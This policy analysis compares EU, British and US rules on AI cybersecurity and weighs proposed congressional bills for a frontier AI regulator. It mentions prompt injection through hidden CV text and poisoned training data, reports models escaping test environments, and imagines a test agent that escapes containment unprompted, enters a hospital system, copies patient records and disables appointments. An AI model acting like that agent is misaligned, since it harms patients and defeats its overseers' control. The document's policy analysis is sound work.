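The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains two main duties on cybersecurity. One, in Article 15, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against corrupted training data and models, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. Inputs designed to cause errors fairly clearly include the hidden instructions used in agent hijacking, although the article does not name that attack.

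Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. Developers must test such a model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The article therefore requires a developer both to guard its model's weights against theft and to find out whether the model could help someone break into other systems.

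The duty also covers open-weight models above the threshold, whereas the American testing framework reportedly leaves open-weight models out. The act exempts open-source models from some paperwork but removes that exemption when a model poses systemic risk. A Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe has the same duties as OpenAI, though the EU will find it hard to withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

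The AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has more than 125 staff, supervises these developers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code from July 2025 gives developers one accepted way to comply. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, within five days of learning of it. The planned American rule on incident reports would instead place the duty on the organisation that suffers an attack.

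The Cyber Resilience Act, the general counterpart to the AI Act, covers almost all software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. It exempts some products that have their own rules, such as medical devices and cars. Manufacturers must design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and fix later flaws free of charge for a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

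ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives advice and coordinates the national agencies. It is small, with an annual budget of about €25 million, and cannot give orders to companies. National authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act and most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. ENISA's most practical role is handling reports. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has had 24 hours to send a first warning to ENISA and a national response team, and 72 hours to send details.

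In 2023, ENISA also published a framework for AI security that closely matches the American proposal. It has three layers: general cybersecurity for the computers and networks that AI runs on, extra measures for AI, and further measures for particular industries. ENISA expected organisations to start with the general layer and add to it.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but the harmonised standards were late and companies complained that they could not prepare without them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The main duties of the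 Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027.

This arrangement only partly covers an office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reading mail and summarising files is not normally a high-risk use, so Article 15 would not protect the assistant's users. Article 55 might apply to the company that developed the underlying model. The assistant's own security would depend mainly on the Cyber Resilience Act, if it counts as a product or as an essential remote part of one. The 24-hour reporting duty would not have applied to the EchoLeak flaw, because nobody had exploited it.

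### One recruitment program under both laws

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications, and customers install it on their own servers. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, and installed software is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, so the company has to comply with both laws.

An applicant could hide white text in a CV that tells the program to rank it first. Someone else could corrupt the past hiring decisions the program learns from. A more traditional intruder could steal thousands of CVs through an unpatched flaw. The AI Act addresses all three attacks, and so does the Cyber Resilience Act, because it requires manufacturers to assess the risks to their products and protect data from unauthorised access and manipulation.

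Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets a company use its compliance with that act to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies if the product and the company's procedures for handling flaws meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the company's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The company would begin with a single assessment that lists the three threats. It might then make the program read only text that a person could see on the page, record where the program's training data came from, and restrict access to stored CVs. Its testers would submit CVs with hidden instructions and count how often the ranking changed. They would also scan the program for known flaws. The company would put the results in one technical file. Both laws generally allow a company to assess this kind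 of product itself, so it would not have to pay an outside body. It could then sign one declaration covering both laws and put the CE mark on the program.

This procedure still includes AI-specific tests. The company must show that hidden instructions do not control the ranking, which a clean vulnerability scan would not show. But it does not have to prove twice that its passwords, updates and access controls are adequate.

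The AI Act also regulates whether the ranking is accurate, whether the training data are biased and whether a person can overrule the program, but the assessment does not cover these. One attack can also require two separate reports. If an attacker exploited a flaw to make the program reject every applicant from one ethnic group, the company would have to report the flaw through ENISA's system within 24 hours. It would probably also have to report a breach of fundamental rights to the national authority under the AI Act, normally within 15 days.

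The shared route has two further limits. For some sensitive products, such as firewalls, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter assessment applies to the cybersecurity requirements even where the AI Act would allow self-assessment. And if the recruitment company offered its program only through a website, with nothing to install, the Cyber Resilience Act would generally not apply, and the company would have to demonstrate compliance with Article 15 directly. Since suppliers sell so much AI as an online service, the shared route may help fewer of them than its drafters hoped.

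If the program runs on another company's large model, Article 55 requires the model's developer to protect and test it. The developer must also tell the recruitment company what the model can and cannot do, but this information may not include useful figures on hijacking, because Europe has no agreed test for it either. The recruitment company remains responsible for the complete program.

### What the United States could copy

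The three systems differ most in who can force a company to act.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may compel | CISA and the NSA, over government systems; no agency in the ordinary course over AI developers | Sector regulators, over essential services | The Commission, over developers of general-purpose models; national authorities, over high-risk systems and most products |
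| Who tests models | CAISI, and the NSA in secret | AISI | Developers; the AI Office can also test or hire experts |
| Who turns results into advice | CISA, NIST and CAISI | Mainly the NCSC | ENISA, national agencies and standards organisations |

Britain's agencies have less power over government computers than CISA does, but the path from a test to a warning is shorter. The NCSC knew the design of Zero Energy before AISI ran the test, so its staff could judge the result without starting from a finished report. CAISI and CISA could do the same under their existing powers. CISA staff could review the design of a CAISI test, see the results before publication and have advice ready for the day they are published. The two agencies could arrange this through the existing TRAINS taskforce. CISA would need enough staff to spare someone for the job, and CAISI would need permission to publish.

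The NCSC's position inside GCHQ is much harder to copy. The nearest American equivalent would be putting CISA inside the NSA, but Congress gave the work to a civilian department, and AI developers already have reason to worry about how the NSA uses the models it receives. Britain also has far fewer organisations to reach. The United States has tens of thousands of water systems, while England and Wales have fewer than 20 regional water companies, so a British official can telephone all of the companies in a day.

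The EU has legal power over developers that CAISI and AISI both lack, including the power to demand access to a model, but it is weaker at testing. The AI Office was still buying in much of its expertise when its powers took effect, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in evaluating dangers such as hacking.

American agencies would need a new law to adopt the EU's powers over developers. They could not adopt its product assessments either, because the United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark for software. They could more easily borrow the idea behind Article 12. NIST could state in its agent overlay which evidence from an ordinary SP 800-53 assessment also counts towards the AI-specific guidance, and which questions need a separate test. A company with an email agent would then submit its access records once and spend the rest of its effort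 testing whether the agent can be hijacked.

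## Bills in Congress that would create an AI regulator

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would give a US agency legal power over AI developers: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

### How the three bills came about

The FRONTIER Act follows a longer draft that would have put CAISI into law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for discussion. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that the draft's opening part covered both CAISI and the rules for frontier models. The online news page Your AI Reference (2026) reported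 that CAISI would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its present funding. The draft would also have extended the 2015 law on sharing threat information through fiscal year 2035. In exchange, it would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. It placed the developers that spent the most on AI in higher tiers.

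That same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, then wanted to add rules on keeping models inside their test environments and to hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version.

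The SAFE AI Act appeared on the same day as an outline from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It has since become a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

None of the three bills is likely to pass in its present form. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but the bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump's June order expressly avoided creating a compulsory licence for AI models.

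### Who would test, set standards and block a model

The bills differ most in who examines a model and what requirements it must meet. The table draws mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison written for the news site Transformer. "Not covered" marks points missing from that article.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
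| CAISI | Not covered | Not covered | Gains power to set limits for developers |
| CISA, NIST's cybersecurity staff and the NSA | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who sets standards | No binding federal safety standards | Not covered | The government |
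| Who may block a model | The government | The government, whose approval each release needs | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who receives incident reports | Not covered | Not covered | Reporting is compulsory; recipient not covered |

A new regulator would not automatically take over the older agencies' work. CISA's power to issue directives, its duty to write a reporting rule, and NIST's role in setting standards for federal systems all come from existing statutes, which stay in force unless Congress changes them. The NSA's role in testing models is less protected because it rests on a presidential order, which a new statute could override. If the final bills do not address the older agencies, the regulator would probably be added to the present arrangement, and officials would have to sort out the overlaps.

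The SAFE AI Act would change CAISI the most. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI make developers accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. CAISI could then in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Developers now share unreleased models with CAISI knowing that it can only advise them. They might share less if CAISI could use what it learned to slow them down, although evaluators working inside a company would depend less on what the company volunteered.

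The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The Act would at least give companies a known procedure, unlike the unpublished voluntary framework. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding standards. The regulator would have to decide case by case what counts as dangerous, so developers could not be sure beforehand that their models would pass.

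Authority over a model's release also comes too late to prevent some failures. The models that reached Hugging Face were still in testing, so requiring approval before release would not have stopped them. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, but they would still need a secure place to run their tests. Subramanyam's proposed containment rules address that problem more directly than any of the tests do.

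### Proposals that stop short of a regulator

Several members of Congress would rather strengthen CAISI than replace or transform it. The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would establish CAISI by law within NIST and have it work on voluntary standards, according to Briefly's *Tech bills of the week*. That would settle where CAISI belongs and make it harder for a later administration to close it, but it would not require any company to hand over a model. The bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June, which includes $20 million a year for CAISI, would also do more to secure the centre's future than to give it power over developers.

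Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors by themselves. The office of Rep. Whitesides, one of the bill's leaders, presents it as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who asked for ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Some of this work is relevant to security, because a model that can improve AI systems may also improve their ability to hack. But CAISI is so small that it would have to move staff from other work, and its hijacking tests are an obvious candidate.

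Cantwell has also asked the administration to act without waiting for a law. In early October she set out six principles for legislation and executive action in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Within about a week, she and Senator Mike Rounds wrote a letter asking federal agencies for safety standards and more rigorous testing. NIST and CAISI could start on both tasks under their present powers, and CAISI could bring in other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce. The letter's approach is the quickest of these proposals, but the agencies would still depend on developers' consent.

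Another proposal is for a federal body to investigate hacks that AI systems carry out. From 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts under the Department of Homeland Security, did similar work, investigating major cyber incidents and publishing its findings. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and in January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. To avoid a similar dismissal, a body for AI incidents would need a basis in statute. It would also need the power to demand logs, because the best evidence of what an AI agent did is usually on its developer's servers, and a staff that included both model testers and incident responders. If it only investigated and made recommendations, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for air crashes, it could work alongside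 either a regulator or the present agencies.

### What one regulator could do better

The main argument for a regulator is that it could act when a company refuses to cooperate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made this argument to the Senate in a letter of 16 September. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation could impose them on every company. Companies' reported refusals to let Britain's AI Security Institute test new models support both arguments.

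The government has already compelled one developer, Anthropic, but only through export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June. Announcing a bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require a way to shut AI systems down, the Office of Rep. Lieu said the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Trahan called existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (Whitford, 2026). Lieu and Trahan both have bills to promote, but the June episode fits their descriptions. A statute could specify when the government may stop a model, what evidence it needs and how a company can appeal. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process along with civil penalties and emergency powers. However, an emergency order could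 not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The other advantage is clear responsibility. A developer with a dangerous test result could take it to one office, and Congress would know whom to question if that office did nothing. At present the developer might go to CAISI, the NSA, CISA or the White House, and each could reasonably assume another was handling it. But a regulator makes responsibility clear only for the matters it covers. If the new office supervises models while CISA receives incident reports and the NSA runs a secret test, the developer will have one more office to choose from when reporting a result.

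### What the existing agencies could do better

A frontier AI regulator would know AI companies well but would lack CISA's contacts with hospitals, utilities and software vendors. It could build those contacts only slowly, and it would compete with CISA for the same security staff.

Developers could also face two overlapping sets of rules. If the regulator wrote its own standard for protecting model weights, a developer with federal customers might have to prove much the same thing under both that standard and NIST's catalogue. Congress could prevent much of this duplication by telling the regulator to accept evidence of compliance with NIST's controls and to write its own requirements only for matters those controls leave out, such as containing an agent during a test. The EU took a similar approach for products covered by both of its laws. States could add a third set of rules, since none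 of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would apply from about September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. By comparison, OpenAI's models went from failing Britain's hardest cyber test to passing it within a few months.

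Existing agencies can be slow too. Congress told CISA in March 2022 to write its rule on incident reports, and CISA had not finished more than four and a half years later. The speed of the older agencies is a good argument for keeping them when the work needs only guidance, as with the October advice on agent incidents, but a weak one when the work needs a binding rule.

Funding would limit either approach. If the government put five evaluators in each of ten AI companies, at $250,000 each a year in salary and overheads, they would cost $12.5 million a year. That is more than Congress gave all of CAISI for 2026, and it does not include computing. The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would avoid some of this cost by relying on independent verification organisations. The regulator would then need enough experts to judge the verifiers. It would also need rules about who pays the verifiers, because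 one that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient.

Some supporters of binding rules do not think one agency has to do everything. ARI signed the September letter asking for government-set standards weeks after proposing that CISA lead on protecting AI companies from attack. The two requests are compatible because a government can regulate how companies test their models and leave the security of their buildings and servers to people who already do that work.

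### An agent breaks into a hospital

Suppose an AI company is testing an agent on a long task one Friday evening. Without being told to, the agent reaches the internet through a badly configured gateway, finds an old remote-access device at a hospital, logs in with the default password, copies some patient records and disables the appointment system.

Under the present arrangement, the hospital's staff would know on the first day only that the appointment system had failed and that someone had logged in from outside. They would disconnect the affected machines, switch to paper, and call a response company and the FBI. A 2016 presidential directive gave the FBI the lead in investigating serious cyber incidents and Homeland Security the lead in helping victims, so CISA could offer technical help if it had staff available. The Department of Health and Human Services, the lead agency for the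 health sector, could ask whether other hospitals had seen the same thing. Everyone would probably suspect a criminal gang and prepare for a ransom demand.

The AI company may be better able to tell, from its logs, which device the agent used, which records it copied and whether it still has access. The October guidance advises the company to tell the hospital and the government, but no general federal rule requires it to. California has had a reporting law for frontier developers since January 2026, but that law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk.

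A regulator could make the biggest difference here by requiring incident reports within a short deadline. If a report came in on Friday night, the hospital could close the right device and stop searching for a gang. But the regulator would first have to find someone who could reach the hospital, in practice by calling CISA or the health department, so the report would be more useful if it went to CISA and the regulator at the same time. Congress could get the same benefit without a regulator by extending the 2022 reporting law to companies whose own agents break into other organisations.

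The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt to the model. This would matter on the first day if the company were slow to act, or if the same model were running for thousands of customers and might do the same again. A halt could disrupt other hospitals that use the model in their own work, so the Secretary would need advice from the health department before switching it off. The MONITOR Act's approval procedure would have no effect that evening, because the company had not yet tried to release the model.

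Over the following year, the present arrangement burdens the hospital more than the AI company. If the agent exposed the records of 500 or more patients, federal privacy rules require the hospital to notify them and the health department within 60 days. The department can investigate the hospital's security and fine it. The hospital would also have to report the break-in to CISA if the new rule were in force and covered the hospital. CISA's 2024 draft covered hospitals with at least 100 beds and small rural hospitals with a special federal status.

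The AI company's position is less clear. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended this. CAISI could try to reproduce the escape if the company agreed. The hospital could sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that the company had failed to take reasonable care. The hospital's lawyers would probably cite the voluntary October guidance as the standard of reasonable care.

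Each bill would put more pressure on the company. Under the SAFE AI Act, the company would be liable for the unintended harm its model caused the hospital, and could face civil penalties if it had broken the act's requirements. Government evaluators could check its new gateway before it tested another model. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could refuse to approve the company's next release until it had fixed the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verifier could examine the failure and the government could block a dangerous model, but it would have no binding containment standard to enforce. Under any of these bills, an investigative body could help by publishing an account of the failure detailed enough for other developers to check their own gateways.

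The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not count the agent's model as a frontier model if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although the harm to the hospital would be the same. On Friday night, the hospital could not know whether the model met that threshold, or even that it was dealing with an agent. It needs one place to report any break-in, and CISA is better suited to that than an office whose authority depends on how much computation was used to train a model.

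The remote-access device would also still need replacing, because the next intruder to try its default password might be a person. CISA could warn other hospitals about the device the next day, and the health department could ask about such devices when it reviews their security. A regulator for frontier AI would have little to do with either task.
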